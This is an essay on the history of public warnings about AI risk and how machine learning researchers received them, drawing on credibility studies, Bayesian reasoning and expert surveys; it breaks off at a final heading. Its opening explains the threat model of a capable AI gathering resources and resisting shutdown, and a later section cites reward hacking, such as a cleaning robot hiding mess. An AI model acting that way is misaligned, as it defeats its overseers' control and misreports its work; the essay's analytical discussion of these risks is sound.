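# Who warned about AI risk, and how machine learning researchers responded

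## Why would it matter who gives the warning?

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe for a society or for all of humanity. The best-known argument for it starts from the fact that companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, while nobody has a reliable way to make such a system pursue the goals its designers intended. A very capable system with the wrong goals would have reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off, since both help with almost any goal, a pattern known as instrumental convergence. People might then lose control of it for good. In May 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics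 and nuclear war.

Specialists disagree widely about the size of the risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, who puts it at effectively zero. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. When experts disagree this much, listeners who cannot judge the arguments for themselves will rely partly on who is making them.

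Who gives the warning can matter even to machine learning researchers, because knowing how to train a model is different from knowing the case for AI risk. These researchers work at universities or companies on programs that learn from data, and nearly all current AI comes out of that work. But when Field surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, 63% had at most heard the phrase "instrumental convergence". Many researchers therefore meet the argument as outsiders do, through a philosopher's book or a billionaire's interview. They may also resent such people speaking about their field. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, partly to find out whether the few powerful voices in the public debate represent them.

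Those voices have changed a good deal since 2000:

| When they became prominent | Messengers | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 2000 | Technologists and independent writers | Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems; Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Singularity Institute |
| 2014–2015 | A philosopher, a physicist and entrepreneurs | Nick Bostrom, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Bill Gates |
| From 2014 | An established AI scientist | Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook |
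| 2023 | Founders of modern machine learning | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio |
| 2023 | Heads of the companies that train the most capable models | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) |
| From 2024 | Former employees of those companies | Jan Leike and Leopold Aschenbrenner, both formerly of OpenAI |

The rows are rough. Musk, for instance, warned as an entrepreneur and later founded an AI company of his own.

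### Credibility and cues

In the classic experiment on messengers, Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students short articles on four disputed questions and varied the name printed at the end. One article was about whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine. Some students saw it attributed to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, and others saw the same text attributed to *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper. Beforehand, about 94% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and about 1% had rated *Pravda* trustworthy.

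Across the four topics, opinion moved towards the article in a net 23.0% of cases when it carried a trusted name and 6.6% when it carried a distrusted one. The name affected whether students accepted the argument, but not how well they learned the facts. Four weeks later the gap had gone, as agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen. Students apparently remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its author. Hovland and Weiss did not expect the gap to fade when people link an issue so closely with a speaker that they recall the two together, which may better describe a celebrity who warns about AI year after year.

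The main analysis covered only 61 students, and the experiment had no unsigned version of the articles. Hovland and Weiss pointed out that without this neutral baseline, they could not tell whether a trusted name makes an article more persuasive or a distrusted name makes it less so. The same difficulty arises in judging whether industry figures built credibility for AI risk or provoked a backlash.

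Oppenheimer knew more about reactors than *Pravda*, and American students also thought him more honest. Hovland's group later separated these two qualities, defining credibility as "expertness" plus "trustworthiness" (quoted in Mualla, 1986, *Message Variation and Source Credibility in Advertising*). *A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies* defines expertise as a speaker's capability of giving accurate information and trustworthiness as the intention to give it. The head of an AI company plausibly scores high on expertise and lower on trustworthiness, while the reverse may be true of a philosopher. *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), a review of five decades of experiments, concluded that highly credible sources are usually more persuasive, though it also found conditions under which credibility is a liability.

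A more recent experiment on climate change measured the two parts separately. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, asked 2,545 Americans to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans cause climate change. At each level, participants reported their own belief and rated the scientists' skill at detecting the truth and their bias, meaning whether they would take the same position whatever the evidence. Higher consensus raised belief on average. In the control group, changes in how participants saw the scientists, especially their skill, accounted for up to about 40% of that effect, but only 9% in one follow-up sample. Reading a paragraph on the long history of climate science, which didn't claim that humans cause the warming, raised belief by about two more points on a 100-point scale.

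When the imagined consensus rose from 97% to 99%, 54% of participants lowered their belief. Near-unanimity can be a sign of skill but can also look like collusion, and Orchinik and colleagues found that participants' ratings of both skill and bias rose with consensus. The experiment varied how many scientists agreed, not who was speaking, so it bears on AI risk only indirectly. Still, it suggests that a long list of signatures may not impress everyone in the same way.

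Political scientists study a different mechanism, the elite cue, which is a signal from a prominent figure that people use to decide what someone on their side should think. People can follow such a cue without judging the figure's expertise. A voter who knows nothing about tariffs, for example, may adopt their party leader's view simply because the leader holds it. Tappin (2023), in *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects*, counts party cues among the best-established influences on political opinion, with effects that vary substantially between studies. However, Joshua Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff, whose work on foreign policy appears in the Weatherhead Center's *Elite Cues or Social Cues?*, observe that the public often disagrees with united elites, and argue that people bring principles of their own.

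Cues and credibility can interfere with each other. Young and de‐Wit (2025), in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, mention that Republicans who learned that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden in the 2020 presidential election came to see the journal as more biased. A scientist who warns about AI alongside one party's politicians could likewise seem more biased to the other party's supporters.

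### What a warning is worth

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a simple way to put these ideas together. Let $R$ be the hypothesis that the danger is real and $W$ the event that a particular speaker warns about it. Then

$$\frac{P(R \mid W)}{P(\text{not } R \mid W)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not } R)} \times \frac{P(W \mid R)}{P(W \mid \text{not } R)}$$

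The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, the chance that this speaker would warn if the danger were real divided by the chance that they would warn if it were not. If the ratio is one, the warning is not evidence either way. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) uses this ratio to measure how informative a piece of evidence is, and shows how the reliability of a source affects it.

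All the numbers in this table are invented. The listener starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 19.

| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Ratio | Listener's belief afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientist with no stake | 40% | 10% | 4 | about 17% |
| Company head who gains from the attention | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | about 6% |
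| Employee who gives up shares in order to speak | 20% | 2% | 10 | about 34% |

The company head is the most likely of these people to warn about a real danger, but their warning changes the listener's view least. A financial stake weakens a warning because it raises the chance that the speaker would give it even if there were no danger (the third column). Talk of enormous power may attract investors, or bring rules that only rich companies can follow. A personal cost lowers that chance. The employee would often stay silent even about a real danger, but would hardly ever give up shares to warn about an imaginary one.

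Young and de-Wit note that bias can be sincere, since people's reasoning and sources of information may tilt their beliefs without their knowing it. In their model, an unbiased expert reports the truth, an unbiased non-expert speaks at random, and a fully biased speaker says whatever suits their side. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a speaker has an 80% chance of being an expert. With no bias, the ratio is 9. If the audience suspects a 50% chance that a bias towards warning alone decides what the speaker says, the ratio drops to about 1.7, and the speaker's expertise does little to make the warning convincing. If the suspected bias is against warning, the ratio stays at 9, because such a speaker would warn only when bias was not deciding what they said.

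Young and de-Wit tested the model on 145 British participants, who read dialogues about government policies in a fictional country. The source was either the head of a policy institute or a construction worker, and leaned towards the government, towards the opposition or towards neither. Experts were more persuasive than non-experts, and partisans were more persuasive when they spoke against their own side, as the model predicts. Speaking against one's leaning is not quite the same as losing something by speaking, so the experiment supports the third row of the table only by analogy.

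It is hard to tell whether the head of an AI company gains or loses by warning about AI. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, describes such warnings as "part fundraising" and "part justifying their existence". Anthropic, whose chief executive is one of the best-known people giving them, had raised 30 billion dollars that February. Axios also acknowledges that the warnings may simply be honest. They could also hurt a company, since telling the world that its product might end civilisation could frighten off customers and invite regulators. A listener who finds that more plausible should treat the same speech as stronger evidence of danger. Two reasonable people with the same views about AI can therefore draw different conclusions from one chief executive's warning, because they judge the speaker's incentives differently.

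The model also distinguishes warnings that are ignored from warnings that backfire. A ratio near one leaves the listener's belief in the danger almost unchanged. A warning lowers that belief only if the ratio is below one, which means the listener thinks the speaker is more likely to warn when there is no danger, a strong assumption to make about anyone. A milder backlash reduces the listener's trust in the speaker. In the models that *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* examines, an implausible claim such as "the Earth is flat" reduces the listener's belief that the person making it is reliable. By the same reasoning, a researcher who already considers AI catastrophe absurd would conclude from a physicist's warning that physicists know little about AI, and would give the physicist's next warning less weight.

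The number of people giving a warning matters only to the extent that they are independent. Suppose two unconnected scientists are each four times as likely to warn if the risk is real as if it is not. Together, their warnings would raise a listener's estimate of the risk from 5% to about 46%. If the second scientist is only repeating the first, the second warning adds nothing.

### What counts as acceptance

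A warning can succeed by leading a researcher to think catastrophe more probable, give the problem higher priority, sign a public statement, or change what they work on. One of these changes can happen without the others. For example, a researcher who puts the risk at 2% may want a large research effort, while one who puts it at 20% may think there is nothing useful to do yet.

Field's survey shows how far the choice of question matters. In it, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 42% also agreed that artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists, is too far away to be worth worrying about. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19% must have agreed with both statements. One could quote the first figure as proof that the field has accepted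 the warning, or the second as proof that much of it has not. (Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, so neither figure is a safe estimate for the whole profession.)

Signatures are even harder to interpret. *Why They're Worried* (2023) reports interviews with experts who signed the pause letter, a March 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month halt to training the largest models. James Koppel worried most about existential risk. Moshe Vardi valued the letter as a statement from technology leaders that AI is too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates knew that its main signatories gave it "a potential for public impact". Some signatories' fame may have helped recruit others who did not necessarily share their fears. Changing one's own research programme is a better sign of conviction, because it can take years of work.

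### Messenger, message and events

If researchers take AI risk more seriously now than they did in 2014, it is hard to tell how much of the change is due to Hinton and Bengio, whom the field respects far more than it respects Musk, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about half a year before the extinction statement. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) credits the chatbot's rapid adoption with unprecedented academic interest in the broader implications of AI, and Field notes that its release changed how survey respondents saw progress towards human-level intelligence. Researchers could see the new systems for themselves, so the release may have both prompted some scientists to start warning about AI and changed their colleagues' opinions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) advises caution in comparing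 polls from different years, partly because AI has advanced and partly because the polls differ in who answered and in what setting. In July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with the wording of the extinction statement, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

The message changed as well. Joy and Bostrom had to argue about machines that did not exist, but by 2023 speakers could point to a product. Content has its own effect on audiences. In message tests on 1,063 people, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children were the most mobilising. If the speaker and the subject change together, any change in the audience could be due to either.

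Random assignment solves this only if it varies one thing at a time. Field gave each respondent one of four texts, by Russell, Joy, Aschenbrenner or a journalist at *Wired*, but the texts differed in argument and style as well as author. Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, varied the source of the information independently, with scientists, governments and AI companies among the options. But the 635 participants were Chinese adults from an online panel, and an ordinary reader may care about a scientist's name for reasons that another scientist would not share. Testing how an author's name affects machine learning researchers' response to an argument would require showing them the same argument under different names, and showing it to some of them with no name.

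## How did researchers react to Musk, Hawking, Gates and Bostrom?

The first warnings to reach a mass audience came within about nine months of each other. In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three co-authors wrote in *The Independent*, a British newspaper, that creating AI "would be the biggest event in human history" but might also be the last. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes the passage. That summer Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that greatly exceed human ability in virtually every domain. In a passage that BioEdge reprinted, he wrote that people facing that prospect are "like small children playing with a bomb".

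Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August, adding that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Later that year he told an audience at MIT that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Bill Gates expressed concern in January 2015 while answering questions on Reddit. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) welcomed him to "the A.I. panic of 2015".

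Some AI researchers tried in person to talk Musk out of his fears about AI. On 19 November 2014 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, invited him to dinner in Palo Alto, along with two leading researchers from Facebook's new AI laboratory and two other executives. Yann LeCun, who ran the laboratory, described the evening in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018). The Facebook guests argued that Musk was wrong, and he answered, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." Neither Musk nor LeCun seems to have changed the other's mind. A few weeks later Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of top AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

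### Objections to the speaker and to the argument

Much of the public response was about who was giving the warnings. In May 2015 the technology writer Ramez Naam, in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, wrote of Musk, Hawking and Gates that "None of them are AI researchers", and collected remarks by people who were. One of them, LeCun, said that most people who asked how to stop a superintelligent machine from removing its own safeguards were not AI researchers "or even computer scientists". Naam did not mention that the AI scientist Stuart Russell had co-written Hawking's article, which the public apparently attributed to Hawking alone.

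Researchers criticised Musk again in July 2017, after he told a meeting of American governors that AI was a fundamental risk to human civilisation. His companies supposedly gave him special access to the most advanced systems. David Ha, a deep learning researcher at Google, replied that he had such access too and was "not impressed at all by it", according to Futurism's *AI Researchers Disagree With Elon Musk's Warnings About Artificial Intelligence*. Pedro Domingos, a machine learning researcher at the University of Washington, responded with a sigh on Twitter. He also told *Wired* that many in the field had tried to educate Musk, as reported in *The Fearless Side of the Great Debate* (2017).

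The strength of this objection depends on the claim. People who trained AI systems for a living knew better than Musk or Hawking what the systems of 2015 could do. But their experience was much less useful for predicting how a far more capable machine would behave, since nobody had built one.

Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, went further and questioned Musk's good faith. He called Musk "irresponsible, disingenuous" in an interview with Carmichael, in *Why the Artificial Intelligence Community Doesn't Like Elon Musk*. Musk invested heavily in AI, Etzioni pointed out, and at the same time used "literally religious imagery to attack and impugn the field". Etzioni added that he didn't want to attribute a motive to him, though "disingenuous" comes close to doing so. Musk's own explanation was that he had put money into the AI company DeepMind to keep an eye on it.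 Someone who sincerely feared AI might well do that, and so might someone who simply expected it to be profitable, so the investments are weak evidence either way. (Critics later accused the heads of AI companies of using warnings to promote their products, which is a different complaint.)

The critics had interests of their own. LeCun worked for Facebook, and Andrew Ng, another frequently quoted sceptic, was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. LeCun had written in 2013 that hype "killed AI four times in the last five decades", meaning that funders cut research budgets when the field failed to meet expectations. On this view, warnings about godlike machines also exaggerate what AI can do, and researchers lose funding when the machines don't arrive. Researchers could reasonably dislike Musk's speeches for this reason, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

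Etzioni, a leading critic, praised Bostrom in the same interview in which he attacked Musk. He disagreed with many of Bostrom's conclusions, but described him as a philosopher who thinks on a long timescale and "is building a serious research center". Musk had taken much of his case from Bostrom's book, but he talked about demons and *The Terminator*, while Bostrom wrote hundreds of pages of argument. Etzioni's different reactions may therefore reflect how each man argued as well as who he was.

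The imagery may have affected which argument the researchers answered. Etzioni wrote that the popular vision of dangerous AI "equates intelligence with autonomy", as if a clever enough computer would develop a will of its own. Ng said that most people he talked to did not think the field was on a path to sentience. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, dismissed "dread predictions of computers suddenly waking up and turning on us". These are good replies to the danger shown in films, but Bostrom's argument does not require a machine to become sentient. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, by the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, locates the danger in an optimisation process "more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives". Such a system would do harm by pursuing an objective that its designers had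 specified badly.

Other objections did apply to Bostrom's version. LeCun called the question "so far out that we can write science fiction about it". François Chollet, a deep learning researcher at Google, tweeted in 2017 that AI made some existing threats worse and that it was unclear whether it created new ones. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, told the writer Sam Harris in a debate in March 2018, "This is something you have made up", and implied that no evidence could prove Harris's claims right or wrong. Littman wanted people to focus on nearer dangers, such as trading algorithms that crash the economy. Subbarao Kambhampati, then head of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society, said in 2017 that "Mr. Musk's megaphone" was distorting the public debate. He also countered Musk's authority with that of the Obama administration,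 whose 2016 report on AI contained no such worries.

Bostrom had already addressed the objection about timing, writing that it was "no part of the argument in this book" that a breakthrough was close. Dafoe and Russell added that on 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a great expert can be badly wrong about what is far away, but it doesn't show how often this happens, and many predictions of imminent breakthroughs must also have been wrong. The more persuasive argument is that a problem that may be decades away should be worked on now if it will take decades to solve. Brooks could still reply that nobody can usefully prepare for a machine whose design is unknown.

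### Who counts as an expert?

Scott Alexander replied to Naam's post within days in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, published on his blog Slate Star Codex. He recalled that around 2007 people had told him to come back when someone other than "random Internet crackpots" believed in the danger. After Gates, Hawking and Musk said they were concerned, people asked instead for real experts in the field. Alexander therefore listed highly cited professors and respected industry scientists who worked in AI and had made several strong statements about extreme risk, a near-term "singularity" (a runaway growth of machine intelligence), or both.

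The list included ten living researchers, plus Alan Turing and the mathematician I. J. Good as forerunners. Russell was listed first, and the others included Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards.

Alexander had picked people for their opinions, so his list showed that some eminent researchers held such views but not how common those views were. Naam's list had the same flaw, because he had picked people with the opposite opinions. Alexander's criteria also included people who expected superintelligence but didn't fear it much. Hans Moravec, a roboticist formerly at Carnegie Mellon, for example, regarded intelligent robots as humanity's evolutionary heirs and welcomed them.

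Alexander thought that the controversy was smaller than it looked. LeCun, when asked to clarify his position, had said that even a very unlikely and distant uprising called for some thought and precautionary measures. He added that, according to Yoshua Bengio, who still favoured patience at this point, "we have quite a bit of time". Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, often quoted as a sceptic, considered even a small chance worth some investment. Alexander wrote that both camps wanted a few bright people to start on the problem and nobody to panic or ban anything, though he admitted that serious differences remained over how soon to act. *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) adopted this reading for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk. The reading suited the institute because it needed researchers' cooperation.

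Measuring what share of the field was concerned required a survey. Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller had conducted one in 2012 and 2013, before the famous warnings. They asked four groups when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents also assigned probabilities, totaling 100%, to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to existential catastrophe.

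| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Average chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome | Average chance of existential catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 35% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 36% | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 19% | 6% |
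| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 21% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 31% | 18% |

The 31% in the last row became the headline figure, but about two thirds of the replies came from the two conference groups, whose meetings Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. Among the Greek researchers and the most cited authors, the average was about 20%. That is still remarkable for a technology people were deliberately building, though it is based on 55 responses.

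People who did not answer may also have differed from those who did. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of AI who had given a keynote at one of the conferences, refused to fill in "such a biased questionnaire" and called it a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then followed up with 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected the technology later, but they were too few to settle much. The invitation also carried Bostrom's name and said he would use the results in his forthcoming book, which gave researchers who found the subject silly a reason to delete it and those who admired Bostrom a reason to reply.

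Defenders of the warnings put the survey to work. World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), written in response to the excitement over Musk, Hawking and Bostrom, started from the opinions of the most cited scientists. Etzioni decided to run a poll of his own. In March 2016 the AAAI sent a single question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, an honour for researchers with a long record of important work. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 responses, a rate of 41%:

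| Answer | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Within a decade | None |
| Between 10 and 25 years away | 7.5% |
| More than 25 years away | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni added the last two rows together and described 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon. He published the result in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under the headline that experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity.

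His sample was better than Müller and Bostrom's. It was larger than their group of top authors, it had a higher response rate than that group, and nobody could accuse the Fellows of belonging to a fringe. The flaw was in the question, which asked about dates and never mentioned a threat. Russell had taken part and ticked "more than 25 years", only to find that his answer counted as a lack of concern. Dafoe and Russell noted that one could equally have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. (Many Fellows would have said "several centuries from now" if they could, according to Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, so the third row may hide a lot of very distant dates.)

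The two polls do not conflict. The top-cited respondents gave 2050 as the median year for an even chance of human-level AI, and thought superintelligence would probably take years longer. Anyone who agreed with them would have ticked "more than 25 years" on Etzioni's 2016 form, meaning after 2041. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Müller and Bostrom *had* asked about harm, and that more than half of the top-cited respondents gave at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. That group had 29 people, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15.

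Etzioni's article had also quoted an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. Dafoe and Russell objected to the personal attack, and Etzioni apologised to Bostrom privately and also in print. But his poll question had also named Bostrom, beginning "In his book, Nick Bostrom has defined". Since both surveys carried Bostrom's name, we can't use either to separate what researchers thought of the danger from what they thought of him.

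### The same concern from AI researchers

While this argument ran in public, some of the same people also met privately. At the start of January 2015, the Future of Life Institute gathered AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers in San Juan, a meeting it describes in *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). Nine of the eleven members of the scientific organising committee were AI scientists or founders of DeepMind. Musk spoke in a session titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and so did Bart Selman, a professor of computer science at Cornell. The organisers let in no journalists, and participants agreed not to share anyone's remarks without permission, so researchers could discuss the question without being named in sensational news stories.

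An open letter followed within days. By 11 January more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Over 8,000 people eventually signed. The text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, recommends more research on making AI robust and beneficial and says that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not use the words "superintelligence", "extinction" or "risk", and its most alarming phrase is "potential pitfalls".

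This meant almost anyone could sign. Musk, Hawking and Bostrom signed, as did Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, and two of the most outspoken critics of the public warnings, LeCun and Etzioni. A signature therefore revealed very little about what the signatory feared, since someone who wanted self-driving cars to brake reliably could endorse every sentence. At the end of the year, the AAAI's magazine printed the letter in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, under the names of Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015). All ten people credited there were AI scientists or founders of AI companies, and none was a celebrity.

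Four days after CSER's announcement, Musk, the most famous person warning about AI, gave the institute $10 million for research. He justified the gift by citing the scientists' signatures: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" (Siegel, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*). The Christian Science Monitor presented the gift differently, under the headline *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015).

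Nearly 300 teams applied for the money. In July the institute chose 37 of them to share about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy, a foundation newly interested in AI risk. Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists projects on superintelligence, including a $1.5 million centre for Bostrom, alongside mainstream computer science. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon, a past president of the AAAI, would work on AI systems that explain their decisions. Tom Dietterich, its president at the time, would study how a learning system can detect situations its designers did not anticipate. *Terminator Genisys* opened in cinemas that week, and Max Tegmark, the physicist who led the institute, said the *Terminator* scenario "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI".

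Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* said the foundation had grown more worried about funding proposals that nominally addressed safety but continued work the applicants would have done anyway. The budgets were small, averaging around $60,000 a year for many of the projects, less than the foundation would expect one graduate student to cost. Still, the institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Open Philanthropy also believed that the institute's grant programme had made safety research seem more legitimate, though it could not tell by how much. It was hardly a neutral judge, since it had helped to pay for the programme and institute staff reviewed its assessment before publication.

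Russell did more than anyone to present the problem as part of computer science. He argued that AI is likely to succeed and that unconstrained success brings huge risks as well as huge benefits, so the field should ask now how to get the benefits without the risks. He compared safety to containment in nuclear fusion, which fusion researchers treat as one of their own primary problems. On this view, concern about AI shows confidence in the field, whereas Musk's talk of a demon had sounded like an accusation. Russell also reported that senior colleagues who had never voiced concern in public were "privately thinking" that the issue was serious. Nobody can check this report, but it fits with the fact that so many were willing to sign the letter.

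Russell's standing also gave him access to institutions. A programme director at the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic computer science, contacted him partly because of the open letter, and Russell argued for including language similar to the letter's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* reports that in 2016 he launched the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley with $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy.

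Then in June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a collaboration between Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about "accidents", which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that can emerge when designers specify the wrong objective or make mistakes in the learning process. Extreme scenarios about superintelligence, in their opinion, made the discussion needlessly speculative. Their main example was a cleaning robot, which illustrates each of the five problems they proposed:

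- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because going round it would take longer.
- **Reward hacking.** If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it can cover the mess up.
- **Scalable oversight.** It can't ask its owner about every object that might be rubbish.
- **Safe exploration.** It should try out new ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** Habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

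The vase and the covered mess are small versions of Bostrom's problem, because in both the machine does what its objective rewards instead of what its owner wanted. A graduate student could turn them into experiments, which nobody could do with an intelligence explosion. Olah wrote in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016) that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". MIT Technology Review described the paper as Google's attempt at a middle way, at a time when some experts believed that speculation about superintelligence was harming the field.

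The researchers now raising concerns about AI had ties to the people who had raised them earlier. Amodei had sat on the panel that reviewed applications for the Musk-funded grants. Two of his co-authors, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had attended the Puerto Rico meeting and received money from the grant programme. Another co-author worked at OpenAI, which existed partly because Musk had backed it at the end of 2015.

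*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* sorts accidents by where the technical design process went wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) criticized this scheme for focusing too narrowly on the technical system, and matched three of the original paper's problems to real cases to show what the scheme leaves out. A decade earlier, critics had complained that Musk did not understand the technology at all.

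### Did the fame help?

In 2016 Bostrom told Carmichael that someone has to identify the issue to attract money and talent, but that beyond this point "the alarm is counterproductive". Alarm would alienate AI researchers, who would have to put any safety techniques into practice. Bostrom still admired Musk, mainly for funding research when others only talked.

Musk's money is the clearest benefit. Without him there would have been no $10 million programme in 2015, and perhaps no OpenAI. His fame is harder to credit, because concern within the field was much older. When Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, polled 67 computer scientists in the early 1970s, about half of those who answered a question on machines taking over human affairs called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. The AAAI convened a panel on long-term AI futures in 2008–2009. Even Etzioni had co-written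 a widely read paper on long-term safety in 1994, as a contributor to *Etzioni* pointed out. Fame probably did speed things up, since Alexander credited the crowd of famous names with getting the subject past "crackpots". But he also said that the press then began looking for experts to say that the celebrities were wrong.

There is less evidence of lasting harm than the angry quotations might suggest. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, watched all four of the White House's symposia on AI that summer and noticed that researchers often stood up to insist that the discussion stick to short-term issues. As late as 2018, Etzioni told an audience that worrying about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists, and that the people on Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers. These reactions show irritation with the subject, but they don't show that Musk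 kept anyone from working on safety, and nobody seems to have asked whether he did.

Progress in AI was also changing minds. In January 2016 DeepMind revealed that its program AlphaGo had beaten a professional player at the board game Go, two weeks after LeCun had said such a machine was unlikely to exist. By 2018 DeepMind and OpenAI both had groups working on AI safety, and Metz concluded that scientists who had mocked Musk seemed to be moving towards his view. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, still thought both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views were extreme, but he wanted to use the quiet years to prepare. Dafoe told Metz that one could now talk about the risks of AI "without seeming like you are lost in science fiction".

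Celebrity attention seems to have brought money and urgency to AI risk but made concern about it embarrassing to express in public, and researchers seem to have taken up the idea mostly after other researchers had reworded it. Etzioni remained a sceptic, but he shifted a little by specifying what would count as a reason to worry. In 2020 he published a list of warning signs that human-level AI was approaching, which *New article from Oren Etzioni* summarises. They included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and machines that can formulate their own learning problems.

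## Do researchers judge a warning by its author?

Machine learning researchers were more welcoming to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* than to Musk's speeches. The paper and the speeches had different authors and different text, and either difference could explain the warmer response. Finding out which requires showing warnings to researchers and recording how they respond. Only a few people have tried this, nearly all of whom already took AI risk seriously, and none of them tested the same text under different names.

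### Eight texts and 28 readers

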